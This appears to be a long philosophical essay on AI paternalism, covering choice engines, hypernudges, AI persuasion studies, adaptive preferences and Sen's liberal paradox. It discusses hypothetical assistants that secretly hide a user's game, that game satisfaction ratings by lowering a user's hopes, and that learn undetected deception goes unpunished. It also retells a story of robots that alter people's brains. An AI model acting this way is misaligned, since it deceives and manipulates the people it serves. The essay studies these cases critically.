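The well-aimed nudge is better than the ban because it leaves most of the contented players alone. But if 90 of the 100 players would gain by stopping, and the nudge again moved half of them and a tenth of the others, the ban would produce 160 points and the nudge only 88. The badly aimed nudge does harm in the original group, but 26 people play less because of it, so it would look like a success in a trial that measured only hours of play.

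### Choice engines

Existing nudges can be poorly targeted, and AI might target them better. In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein (2025) argues that AI-powered "choice engines" could help people overcome missing information and biases while preserving their autonomy. A preprint of the paper describes evidence that calorie labels affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them.

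A choice engine uses some information about a person and their preferences to recommend one or more options. It does not have to use AI, but a chatbot can serve as one. Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and it suggested eight breeds, an answer he thought was excellent.

He thinks choice engines would be more valuable for choices that trade present costs against future ones. He cites a study of car purchases which found that buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs, discounted at 4% a year, at only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. They would therefore pay only $480 to $1,170 more for a car that saves $3,000 in discounted fuel costs. A choice engine could show a buyer the full saving and recommend a car as "Best For You". It could leave alone a buyer who has considered the saving and still prefers a more powerful car. It could also take account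 of pollution, although steering people for the sake of others isn't paternalism.

Choice engines vary in how paternalistic they are. One that only offers a menu of suitable options may not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one might show an "are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks, and a highly paternalistic one might forbid an option or make it extremely difficult to choose. The assistant is highly paternalistic, because Martin had no reason to look for a game he thought no longer existed. Sunstein warns that engines may be biased and that self-interested companies may use them to exploit customers, so he wants legal safeguards.

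In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) goes further and argues that choice engines can serve the liberal commitment to autonomy and dignity. *Brave New Nudge*, a reply from the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists, argues that the engines' greatest danger is their success. It says Sunstein uses only Mill's argument about knowledge, although he himself remarked that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic."

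The romantic part of the argument is about how people develop. Someone who takes a recommendation engine's advice once may get a better car without weighing the options, and that does little harm. Cosmos Institute argues that if she follows its advice on every important decision for ten years, she can still opt out but no longer has the judgment to do it well. The essay also cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that some knowledge exists only because people try things and live with the results.

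These are mostly predictions. The essay cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students who practised mathematics with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on the practice work but 17% lower on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss, so the harm seems to depend on the design. School mathematics is also an imperfect guide to how people decide whether to move house or leave a partner. Conly's point about attention also applies, since someone who lets software choose her car may think harder about her job.

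A second essay, Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree*, allows for such differences by distinguishing tools that extend a person's deliberation, such as a map, from tools that replace it, such as a chatbot that makes the decision. By this standard, the assistant could show Martin what a month of chess evenings and a month of railway evenings would each involve, and let him compare them. Sunstein's engines could work like this, but an engine that shows only "Best For You" encourages Martin to skip the comparison.

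### Which preference is the true one?

A choice engine that corrects mistakes has to decide what counts as a mistake. *Brave New Nudge* calls the resulting process "constitutional drift": the engine sets the standard for judging a person's choices, its recommendations shape her later preferences, and those preferences then seem to confirm that the engine was right about her.

The economist Robert Sugden, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, raises a deeper objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). The paper criticizes economists for treating people as if a rational agent with stable preferences lived inside a faulty psychological shell. In its example, a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when it isn't. Even with perfect reasoning and self-control, he may still find the cake more attractive when it is in front of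 him, and this involves no error of fact or logic. There may be no answer to what he would choose "without bias", because his desire depends on where the cake is.

Martin might plan three chess evenings on Sunday and then want to play his railway game instead on Tuesday. Sunstein's test favours the Sunday plan, because Martin considers the whole week when he makes it. But on Sunday he doesn't feel how tired he will be on Tuesday, and that tiredness is real. Sugden concludes in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that institutions should give people opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. On that view, the assistant would keep both the chess club and the railway game easily available.

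Sugden's objection has less force when someone is making a plain error. The man with the antifreeze has a stable preference for not being poisoned, as does nearly everyone else. Sunstein has answered Sugden partly by pointing to similar cases, such as a satnav that helps drivers reach a destination they have already chosen. Martin's case could also become clearer if he told the assistant that his evening play was a habit he wanted to break, because the assistant could then follow that preference. Otherwise it has to choose for him between what he wants on Sunday and what he wants on Tuesday, and no amount of data about his behaviour can settle which preference is really his.

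### Autonomy as a part of wellbeing

Perhaps the whole dispute rests on too narrow an idea of wellbeing. Mill called the free development of individuality "one of the leading essentials of well-being". If autonomy is itself part of a good life, an assistant that damages Martin's autonomy also damages his wellbeing, and a properly defined target would include autonomy.

This helps, but it settles the conflict by adding up gains and losses. Suppose meeting new people is worth 0.8 points to Martin and losing control of his evenings counts as a loss of 0.5. Hiding the game still leaves him 0.3 points better off. If losing control counts as a loss of 1 point, the assistant should leave the game alone. Somebody has to choose these weights, and if the city chooses them without asking Martin, it has already overridden him before the assistant decides whether to hide the game.

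The sum also treats autonomy as something to promote, whereas Feinberg thought others should respect it. Martin may have more options and more confidence now that he has friends. If so, an assistant that maximized his lifetime autonomy could have a good reason to override him this once. Feinberg would answer that others may not violate Martin's right to decide now in order to give him more autonomy later.

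The sum also leaves out who wronged whom. If a storm had wiped the game from Martin's tablet, he would have lost the same evenings of play and made the same friends. He could have been annoyed, but he couldn't have complained that anyone had treated him badly. He can make that complaint when the assistant hides the game, but a score for how well his life goes doesn't measure that difference.

If the city added a survey question about how much control people feel they have over their lives, Martin's answer might not change, because he doesn't know what the assistant did. Training a system on such answers could make the problem worse by teaching it that undetected deception carries no penalty.

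Cosmos Institute suggests a stricter view, that flourishing consists in directing one's own life, so nobody else can provide it. Autonomy would then be a condition for the other goods rather than one good among them. Taken literally, this would make Martin's friendships worthless to him because a trick led him to them. That is hard to believe, since he formed them himself and keeps them up. A milder version might say the friendships are worth somewhat less to him, but the assistant could then weigh that loss against the benefits, and the conflict would return.

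### What the assistant could have done openly

Few of these writers would defend the secret version, whatever they think of paternalism in general. They disagree more about two open alternatives. The assistant could list the chess club above the game and tell Martin why, or it could lock the game on club nights without his agreement and tell him it has done so. The entries below describe what each position most plausibly implies.

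| Position | List the club first and explain why | Openly lock the game on club nights |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | Acceptable, as advice he can ignore | Wrong, since his playing harms nobody else |
| Feinberg | Acceptable | Wrong, unless his playing isn't voluntary |
| Shiffrin | Acceptable if he can change the order | Wrong, even if it makes him happier |
| Quong | Acceptable unless it reflects doubt about his competence | Presumptively wrong |
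| Thaler and Sunstein | Acceptable | Too restrictive |
| Conly | Acceptable, but perhaps too weak | Justified if it serves his own goals at a reasonable cost |
| Cosmos Institute | Risky if he stops weighing his evenings himself | Wrong |
| Sugden | Acceptable if both options stay within easy reach | Wrong, because it removes an opportunity |

The assistant could also ask Martin whether he wants to play less. If he says yes, most objections to helping him no longer apply. The hard case is if Martin has read the club's programme, understands and believes the prediction that he would be happier there, and still prefers his railway. Even Conly would then have little reason to stop him, because he would not be defeating his own goals. To insist on the club, the city would have to claim both that company is better for him than the life he wants and that this gives it the right to impose company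 on him.

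## What changes when the paternalist is an AI serving millions?

Doctors, parents and ministries have long overridden people for their own good, and a meddling nephew could have hidden Martin's railway game as easily as the assistant did. A citywide assistant can add more than speed to this kind of paternalism. It can tailor its influence to each resident, adjust it constantly, keep it hidden, apply one policy to everybody and leave a whole city dependent on one supplier.

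### Tailoring and constant adjustment

AI combines a good doctor's knowledge of each patient with a government ministry's reach. Doctors already tailor their advice, and most parents know their child better than any software does, but a ministry that wanted to reach a million people used to have to show them all the same poster.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung gave this combination a name. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Both steer drivers without compelling them, but the hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, while the app works out a new route whenever a driver ignores its suggestion. A hypernudge is a nudge that software keeps personalizing and revising in this way, through three feedback loops:

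- The software changes what a person sees in response to what that person does.
- It sends data back to the designer, who can reuse the data for other purposes.
- It changes what each person sees in response to trends across the whole population.

Singapore's Health Promotion Board, a government agency, runs a system that sends personalized messages to users of its exercise app. Chiam, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Pilot for Health*, tested it for 12 weeks in 2023. They compared 84,764 randomly selected users who were sent messages with 84,903 others, matched on age, sex and activity, who got none. The software chose from 96 messages written by board staff. Someone who walked 3,000 steps a day might get messages meant for people below 5,000, which stopped once she reached 8,000. The software also learned from which messages she and similar users had opened.

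People who were sent the messages recorded 3,829 steps a day, compared with 3,747 in the control group, a difference of 82 steps (2.2%, or about 0.02 standard deviations). The 6.17% figure in the paper's abstract applies only to a less active subgroup of 7,436 people. About 64% of the treatment group never opened a message.

Even the 82 steps are uncertain. The app received data from people's fitness trackers only when they opened it, and some of the messages reminded them to do so, so some of the extra steps may come from more complete recording rather than more walking. The control group got no personalized messages, so the study can't show whether tailored messages worked better than a plain reminder would have. Five of the six authors worked for the company that made the software or held shares in it.

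Yeung calls hypernudges "extraordinarily powerful", which is hard to reconcile with 82 extra steps a day per person. But *NudgeRank* (Chiam, Lim and Teredesai, 2024) reports that the system now serves more than 1.1 million people. If the effect held for all of them, together they would take about 90 million extra steps a day.

I think tailoring is a difference of degree, but constant adjustment is closer to a difference in kind, because the software can switch overnight to a policy that no official has seen. Singapore's officials could at least read all 96 messages. If a language model wrote the messages, they would have millions of different ones to check.

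### Hidden influence

When software influences each person differently, there may be nobody in a position to notice, whereas an aunt or a teacher may notice what parents hide from a child. The philosopher Philipp Koralus makes this point against personalized nudges in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). If one person sees warnings about sugar and another doesn't, he argues, they have no shared experience from which to start a political argument about the warnings. He thinks a general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be as useless as a cookie banner.

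Yeung similarly doubts that notices and consent forms solve the problem. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that agreeing to share data does not mean agreeing to be deceived. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining why the fruit is at the front, but she expects the sign to weaken the nudge. Disclosure doesn't always have that effect, since Shirado and Christakis's bots still raised cooperation after players learned about them.

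Chiam and colleagues write that health nudges have to "be perceived to be coming from a human expert". In Singapore that perception was roughly accurate because experts wrote the messages, but it would be false if a language model wrote them.

### How well AI persuades

An AI assistant can also try to persuade people, and AI now does this better than very skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In one of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.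 They moved participants' ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters by showing them their old conversations and what the AI would have said at each point. The AI still won by 4.1 points. But its lead disappeared when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters had. It had been writing 294 words almost instantly. Its advantage over the debaters seems to be a difference of degree that comes mostly from supplying more information faster.

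AI also influenced people's behaviour. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

These results don't show that an AI could persuade a million people to change how they live. In the policy experiment, people gave their second rating right after the conversation, and an opinion about a policy is probably easier to change than a habit. Luettgau's participants mostly followed a chatbot's personal advice and were no happier for it. Still, world champion debaters are rare, whereas a city could give all its residents access to a more persuasive AI at the same time.

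### One policy and one supplier

A ministry also applies one policy to everyone, but thousands of doctors and teachers carry it out, and they interpret it differently and sometimes ignore it. If a city has 1,000 doctors with 1,000 patients each, and each doctor has an independent 5% chance of being wrong about a new treatment, then on average 50,000 people get bad advice, and the number will nearly always be between 36,000 and 64,000. If one AI with the same 5% chance of being wrong replaces the doctors, the average is still 50,000, but there is a 95% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5% chance that all one million patients do.

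The doctors' patients can also compare the advice they get. If 50 doctors recommend something that the other 950 advise against, somebody will probably ask why. With one AI there is no disagreement to investigate. Koralus worries that a central AI would filter everyone's choices through one model of the world, a concern close to Mill's point about experiments of living. I think this makes such an AI different in kind from a family doctor, though less different from a strict ministry.

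Dependence on a supplier is also familiar, since most cities have one water company. bidt, a German institute that studies digital transformation, notes that governments usually need private companies for data-driven nudging and expects this to shift power further away from individuals. After ten years, the assistant's supplier would hold a detailed record of every resident, and a rival would have to start from nothing. The supplier could also change the assistant overnight. A water company can raise its prices, but it has no way to discuss with each customer whether leaving would be a mistake, as the assistant could.

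### Wanting less

An AI that influences people this closely can also reach its target by persuading them to want less. Their satisfaction may really rise, so this can happen even when the proxy works.

People can come to want less without anyone else's influence. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when it shrinks to fit the available options through a process the person doesn't notice or control. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might.

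Amartya Sen used the idea to criticize measures of wellbeing based on satisfaction. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were generally worse off than widowers, but only 2.5% of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who did not consider their situation unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to compare it with other people's.

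This argument can encourage paternalism, since officials could dismiss any preference they dislike as adaptive. Uma Narayan warned about this in *Minds of Their Own* (2002). Some of the veiled women she discussed disliked the veil but wore it because they would have lost standing and security without it. They knew what they were giving up, so telling them they had merely adapted would have been mistaken and insulting.

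Nobody set out to lower the widows' expectations, but an AI trained on satisfaction might learn to do it. Ruth, another invented resident, has company one evening a week and wants it on five. Every week she rates her satisfaction, and her rating is

10 − 2 × (evenings wanted − evenings had).

The city judges the assistant by the total of Ruth's ratings over two weeks. If the assistant looks for a choir, nothing changes in the first week and Ruth gives a 2. In the second week she has company on two evenings and gives a 4. If the assistant instead tells her that most people her age spend their evenings alone, she is upset and her first rating drops by a point. By the second week she wants company on only two evenings, and she gives an 8 although she still has it on only one.

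| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total | Total by her original hopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a choir | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Lower her hopes | 1 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

The assistant scores better by discouraging her, and it may do so by telling her something true. Nobody has to program it to do this. If it learns by trial and error, it will repeat whatever came before high scores.

Judging the assistant one week at a time would remove the reward for discouraging Ruth. But it would also remove the reward for finding the choir, because she gives a 2 in the first week even if the assistant does nothing.

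### Which Ruth should the AI satisfy?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. Engineers usually train an AI to maximize a fixed reward function, which gives a score to each outcome. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI can alter. In simplified form, a system that responds to people's current reactions maximizes

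R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + R(θ₃, a₃) + …,

where *a* is what the AI does at each step and R is how the person rates it in the state of mind they are in by then.

In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. Over H steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 × (H − 1), which is more than the zero for leaving him alone whenever H is greater than 2. The paper argues that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have roughly this objective.

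Judging everything by a person's original preferences would make Ruth's assistant look for the choir, but it would also hold people to preferences that were harmful or that they have since outgrown. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when he started using the AI, it would keep showing them to him. If Ruth came to enjoy quiet evenings for her own reasons, the assistant would still be trying to fill five of them when she was 90. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. They remain fairly optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

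A thought experiment in the philosopher Richard Arneson's *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006) shows why it is so hard. Arneson imagines a pill that would erase his attachment to his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. He would then want only simple things, such as television and mindless work, and would get them so reliably that his lifetime satisfaction would rise. Unlike Parfit's drug, which added one odd desire to a life, this pill would erase nearly all of a person's existing attachments. Most people would refuse it, but they would be glad afterwards if someone gave it to them secretly.

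One explanation is that the new desires can't justify the pill, because they will exist only if he takes it. If he refuses, nobody is left wanting television and not getting it. But the same argument would rule out counting the desires a child gains by learning the violin, and her parents were surely right to count those. Perhaps the violin is different because she can find out for herself what is good about music, whereas the pill gives Arneson no reasons for his new desires. Ruth's case falls between the two. The assistant gave her a relevant fact, but chose it because it would lower her hopes.

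### Koralus's way out

Ruth could stop using the assistant. But Koralus thinks that as life gets more complicated, people who refuse AI help will make worse decisions than those who accept it, and may lose their agency, meaning their ability to act effectively on their goals. People who let AI frame all their choices, on the other hand, may lose their autonomy, because their priorities will increasingly come from somewhere else. He calls this second outcome "autocomplete for life".

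Koralus proposes that AI should behave like a good philosophy tutor, who asks questions without trying to convert the student. Suppose you think that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks whether a person knows the time if they look at a stopped watch that happens to be right. You will probably change your mind, and the new view is still your own, whoever asked the question. On Koralus's theory, people reason well when their judgments would survive the questions that matter, a condition he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for "question". In another of his examples, you are ordering dinner in a hurry. You would normally choose fish, and would still choose it after thinking it over, but a banner about today's most popular dish makes you worry about missing out, so you order something else.

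Such an assistant might ask Ruth whether she wants five evenings out because she enjoys company or because she dislikes an empty flat. Koralus also wants people to own and control their assistants, keep their conversations private and choose among competing systems. This would directly address the dependence on one supplier.

However, many people use AI to think less, and someone with a broken boiler doesn't want a tutorial. Koralus accepts this and asks only that people respond to important questions when they come up, and that the system keep the effort low. But the system then has to choose which questions come up. It could steer Ruth by asking what would happen if she fell ill alone and never asking whether the choir might bore her. Koralus admits that a manipulator can look like a philosopher, and he requires the system itself to be seeking the truth, but Ruth would find it very hard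 to check whether it was.

Matthieu Queloz raised a related worry about Benjamin Lang's proposal for personalized advisors that reason with their users. Such an advisor could tell someone that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and she would struggle to argue with its perfect memory. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that strong evidence should be hard to resist, and that 30 close friends who all remembered the same thing would be just as hard to contradict. He also specifies that the advisor should take in information only from its user, to keep third parties out. But each friend has a separate memory, whereas a single advisor selects the 132 occasions from thousands. Queloz's worry also applies to Koralus's tutor, and it is more serious because AI in the persuasion experiments persuaded people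 with large amounts of relevant information, which probably feels much like being helped to reason.

I think Koralus's design is good for large personal decisions, provided people can switch systems in practice. It helps less with problems residents share, such as a news feed whose settings suit each of them but make the city angrier.

### A kind and competent ruler

In the cases so far, the AI has had a crude target or a self-interested owner. Suppose instead that it is far more capable than any human government and sincerely wants people to do well.

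In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), a famous warning about paternalistic AI, robots called humanoids arrive in a town with the directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They stop people from driving, cooking and doing anything else that could hurt them. When their inventor remains unhappy and tries to stop them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them. The main character, Underhill, then assures the humanoids that he is happy too, because he is afraid of the same operation. A survey of the town's wellbeing would be worthless by then, because people might report being happy as a result of the operation or out of fear of it.

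But the humanoids aren't very good at benevolence, because their directive leaves out freedom and achievement. A wiser machine would let people do things like cook for themselves. The story is therefore mainly a warning about giving machines too narrow a goal.

Republican political philosophers (named for the Roman republic, not the American party) have an objection that applies even to the wiser machine. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination, and held that one agent dominates another if it can interfere with the other at will. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an order, but the slave is unfree because he lives as he likes only by the master's permission. People who could cook, drive and vote only because a benevolent AI chose to let them would be in the same position. IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging*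 describes a milder worry, that people could become subjects of government by algorithm without being its "creators or controllers".

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer replied to Pettit that freedom depends on how likely interference is. In their view, if the master will certainly never interfere, the slave has lost very little freedom, although he may have lost status. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Thomas Simpson added that a large enough group of citizens could always overpower any individual, so by Pettit's standard nobody has ever been free. Pettit's usual remedy is to give people control over whoever has power, through courts, elections and the right to contest decisions. This would be hard to apply to an AI that can out-argue champion debaters, because it might win every appeal whether or not it was right.

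Perhaps a machine that was unable to become cruel wouldn't be a master. A dam could drown a town, but nobody says that it dominates the people below it, because it has no will. In that case, the machine's owners would be the masters if they could reprogram it. A machine that nobody could reprogram would keep people safe from its owners but leave them stuck with its values.

William MacAskill calls this outcome value lock-in. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he points out that regimes have always changed partly because rulers die, whereas software can copy itself exactly. An AI built in 1952 to promote wellbeing would have had expert support for steering gay men into marrying women, since the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder that year. The association removed the diagnosis in 1973, after gay people had lived openly, organized and protested. A sufficiently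 persuasive AI might have talked them out of doing so. We presumably hold some views that are just as bad, and we can't tell which. Lock-in could also preserve good values, such as the rejection of slavery, but a generation would have to be very confident in its values to fix all of them for that reason.

### What refusal costs

Refusing such a ruler would also do harm. A city of a million people with a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000, roughly Britain's, loses 100 people a year. If the AI could prevent half of these deaths, a ten-year delay to debate domination would lead to 500 more deaths. If it could also raise everyone's life satisfaction by half a point, the city would lose 5 million WELLBYs over the same period. The people harmed by the delay may care much less about Pettit's kind master than the philosophers do.

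Refusing to let people hand decisions to an AI can be paternalistic too. Suppose Ruth understands the risks and wants the AI to run her life. If the city forbids this so that she will keep exercising her own judgment, it is overriding her for her own good. The city could instead forbid it for the sake of her neighbours, because a ruler she accepts would also rule them, but that argument covers only powers over other people. It doesn't justify stopping her from taking the AI's advice about her own evenings.

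The city could accept treatments and advice from the AI while keeping the power to replace it. This would probably save many of the 500 people, but not all of them if some of the benefits depended on giving the AI authority, for instance to move doctors and money quickly between districts. The city could still grant that authority ten years later, but that would be too late for the people who had died in the meantime.

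## Can a planner maximise welfare and still leave people free?

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that no planner can guarantee both to respect whatever residents all agree on and to let them decide even a few private matters for themselves.

### Sen's theorem

Sen's planner knows how each person ranks the available options and has to rank them for the whole group. Write x Pᵢ y for "person i prefers x to y", and x P y for "the planner ranks x above y". The planner has to meet these conditions:

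1. Unrestricted domain: the planner can deal with any rankings that people might have.
2. The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto: if everybody prefers one option to another, the planner ranks it higher. In symbols, if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y.
3. Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have a private matter on which the planner follows their preference, whatever anyone else thinks. If person 1's matter is the choice between x and y, then x P₁ y implies x P y, and y P₁ x implies y P x. Person 2 has the same power over the choice between z and w.

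The planner's ranking also must not run in a circle, because no option in the circle would then be the best.

We can prove that this is impossible by finding, for each way the two private matters can overlap, rankings under which the planner fails.

- If both matters are the same choice, between x and y, let person 1 prefer x and person 2 prefer y. The planner would have to rank each option above the other.
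- If they share one option, say z = x, let person 1 rank the options x, y, w (best first) and person 2 rank them y, w, x. Everybody else also prefers y to w. Person 1's say gives x P y, unanimity gives y P w, and person 2's say gives w P x, which completes a circle.
- If they share no option, let person 1 rank them w, x, y, z and person 2 rank them y, z, w, x. Everybody else also prefers w to x and y to z. The planner then needs x P y, y P z, z P w and w P x, which is again a circle.

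### One free place

A weekly wine-tasting group has one open place, and the city's planner decides who gets it. Ana disapproves of drinking and would rather the place stayed empty, but she would go herself to keep out Ben, who she thinks drinks too much. Ben would enjoy the group, but he would most like Ana to go because he worries that she is isolated.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
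|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nobody attends | Ana attends | Ben attends |
| Ben | Ana attends | Ben attends | Nobody attends |

If Ana has the say over her own attendance, the planner must rank "nobody" above "Ana". If Ben has the say over his, it must rank "Ben" above "nobody". Both of them prefer "Ana" to "Ben", so the planner must respect that too. The result is

Ana > Ben > nobody > Ana.

If the planner sends Ana, it overrides her choice, and if it leaves the place empty, it overrides Ben's. If it gives Ben the place, both of them would rather it had chosen Ana. Measuring how strongly they feel wouldn't help, because Sen's conditions apply however strong the preferences are.

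In Sen's own example, a prude and a lewd reader disagree about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the readers' choices aren't independent, since at most one of them can have the book. The same is true of the free place, but a second place wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose there is room for both Ana and Ben, and each cares more about the other's evening than their own. If each decides for themselves, Ben goes and Ana stays at home, though both would still prefer the reverse.

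### Ways out and what they cost

The philosopher Allan Gibbard would let people trade or waive their rights. Ana and Ben could agree that she will go and he will give up his claim. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) defends this solution, partly because it would be paternalistic to forbid two adults a harmless bargain they both want.

Sen replied that such bargains are hard to enforce. The lewd reader can't make sure that the prude reads the book, and Ben can't make sure that Ana turns up. The city could check her phone's location every week, but she would lose some privacy as well as her evening. Sen also complained that Gibbard gives up rights whenever they conflict with unanimous preferences. Chang answers that only a right's holder can give it up, and does so because something else matters more to them.

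This answer depends on Ana actually agreeing. A planner with good data might predict the bargain and send her to the group without asking. Sen suggested that people might turn down such a deal because they believe in minding their own business. A planner that predicted only how happy they would be with the result could miss that objection.

Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what a planner may decide. People exercise their rights first, which "fixes some features of the world", and the planner chooses among the options that remain. The economist Kotaro Suzumura describes how later writers developed this into theories that treat rights as permitted moves in a game. Ana's right to say no doesn't entitle her to any particular outcome. The cycle doesn't arise, because the planner doesn't have to rank the options that people's own choices settle.

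The drawback is that people may end up with something they all like less than another available option. The planner also keeps more power than it seems to. Suppose it offers the place to either Ana or Ben and, if that person declines, to the other. Both can refuse, but the planner determines who goes by choosing whom to ask first. If it asks Ben first, he accepts because he knows that Ana would decline and the place would stay empty. If it asks Ana first, she accepts to keep Ben out.

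Another way out is to ignore people's preferences about other people's lives. Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) called these external preferences. The planner would then count only Ana's wish to stay at home and Ben's wish to go, and give Ben the place.

The best argument for ignoring some preferences entirely concerns prejudice. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose neighbours hate living near them. A planner who adds up everyone's satisfaction might remove the minority if enough people would be pleased. Chang notes that the planner has to give the prejudice no weight at all, because if it counted even a little, a large enough majority would still outweigh the victims.

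The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out some of a person's preferences fails to treat that person as an equal. Ben's wish for Ana to have company is kind, but the planner would discard it along with the bigotry. The planner would also give Ben the place even though both of them prefer that Ana have it, which violates the Pareto principle. Sen could accept this, since he concluded that unanimous preferences should sometimes be overridden when they rest on meddling. But a planner meant to improve social integration can't easily ignore external preferences, because its task depends on whom people want to spend their evenings with.

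Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, answered that a planner who instead protected only the choices that nobody else minds would add nothing to the Pareto principle. If Ana wants to stay at home and nobody minds, the planner already has no reason to send her out, so she needs a right only when somebody does mind.

### Problems outside the theorem

Sen proved that no planner can cope with every possible set of preferences, but he didn't prove that such conflicts are common. Most residents have probably never thought about who else goes to wine tastings. If Ana cared more about her own evening than about Ben's, she would no longer prefer going herself to letting him go, and the cycle would disappear. Dougherty and Edward (2022) prove more generally, in *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, that cycles can't arise if people's preferences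 about their own private matters are, in a strong enough sense, independent of everything else.

Relying on people's tolerance wouldn't make Ana free by Pettit's republican standard, because she could stay at home only as long as Ben happened not to mind. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that Pettit's kind of freedom leads to a version of the same paradox, and that assuming suitable preferences doesn't easily resolve it.

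The theorem also matters only for choices that people should be able to make for themselves. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) contrasts the colour of someone's wallpaper with state surveillance, where minimal liberalism would give at least two people dictatorial power over part of the system. Street lighting is more like surveillance than wallpaper, so a city can put it to a vote without giving any resident a veto.

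The theorem also doesn't apply to Martin, whose railway game the assistant hid, because nobody else had a preference about his evenings. What would make him happier conflicted with his right to decide, and a planner could face that conflict even if the city had only one resident.

### A weight or a limit?

Since planners can face such conflicts even when Sen's conditions don't apply, their designers have to decide how autonomy should count. In an invented example, a national planner considers moving 5,000 people who live alone into shared housing against their will, and spending the savings on parks. Ten million people would each gain 0.01 points of life satisfaction, and each of the 5,000 would lose 10 points of autonomy on some agreed scale:

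total gain = 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000

total loss = 5,000 × 10 = 50,000

One design includes autonomy in the objective, with a weight λ. The planner maximizes

total gain in life satisfaction − λ × total loss of autonomy.

The housing scheme scores 100,000 − 50,000λ, so the planner adopts it if the weight λ is below 2 and rejects it if λ is above 2. With λ at 1, the planner would move 5,000 people out of their homes for a benefit that hardly anyone would notice. If 100 million people benefited, λ would have to exceed 20 to protect the same 5,000. No fixed weight is high enough to protect them however many people benefit, just as no fixed discount is enough to protect Williams's minority.

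The other design makes autonomy a constraint. The planner maximizes the total gain but may not take more than, say, 1 point of autonomy from anyone who hasn't consented. It rejects the housing scheme no matter how many people would enjoy the parks, because it checks each person's loss separately.

A constraint can rule out very large gains in welfare. Suppose the planner could develop a treatment for loneliness, but only by reading the private messages of 50 people who have refused permission. Ten million people would gain half a point of welfare each, or 5 million points in total. The 50 would lose 2 points of autonomy each, or 100 in total. The constraint blocks the treatment, whereas a planner who weights autonomy by λ would reject it only if λ exceeded 50,000. Those who defend the constraint have to accept that millions of people will stay lonelier so that 50 can keep their messages private.

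One compromise is to let the planner override the constraint when the gain is large enough, for example more than a million points. The planner would then develop the treatment and reject the housing scheme. But if more than 100 million people benefited from the parks, the housing scheme would also pass. The planner also makes the forecasts, so an optimistic planner would override the constraint too often.

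A constraint also has to allow small losses of control. Almost any change to a shared system takes a little control from someone, so a planner with a limit of zero could make almost no such changes.

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell object more generally to giving autonomy its own weight. As Chang describes it, they claim that anyone who values something other than how well off people are will sometimes have to choose an option that makes everyone worse off. Suppose every resident wanted the assistant to plan their weekends. A planner who gives autonomy a high weight might refuse them all. Chang responds by giving unanimous preferences priority, so that other values matter only when people's preferences conflict. A constraint that people can waive would also let the assistant plan their weekends, because every resident would consent.

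### Paying people to choose differently

A planner can also leave every option open and pay people to choose the one it considers best for society. This is the kind of trade Gibbard had in mind, except that the city is one of the parties.

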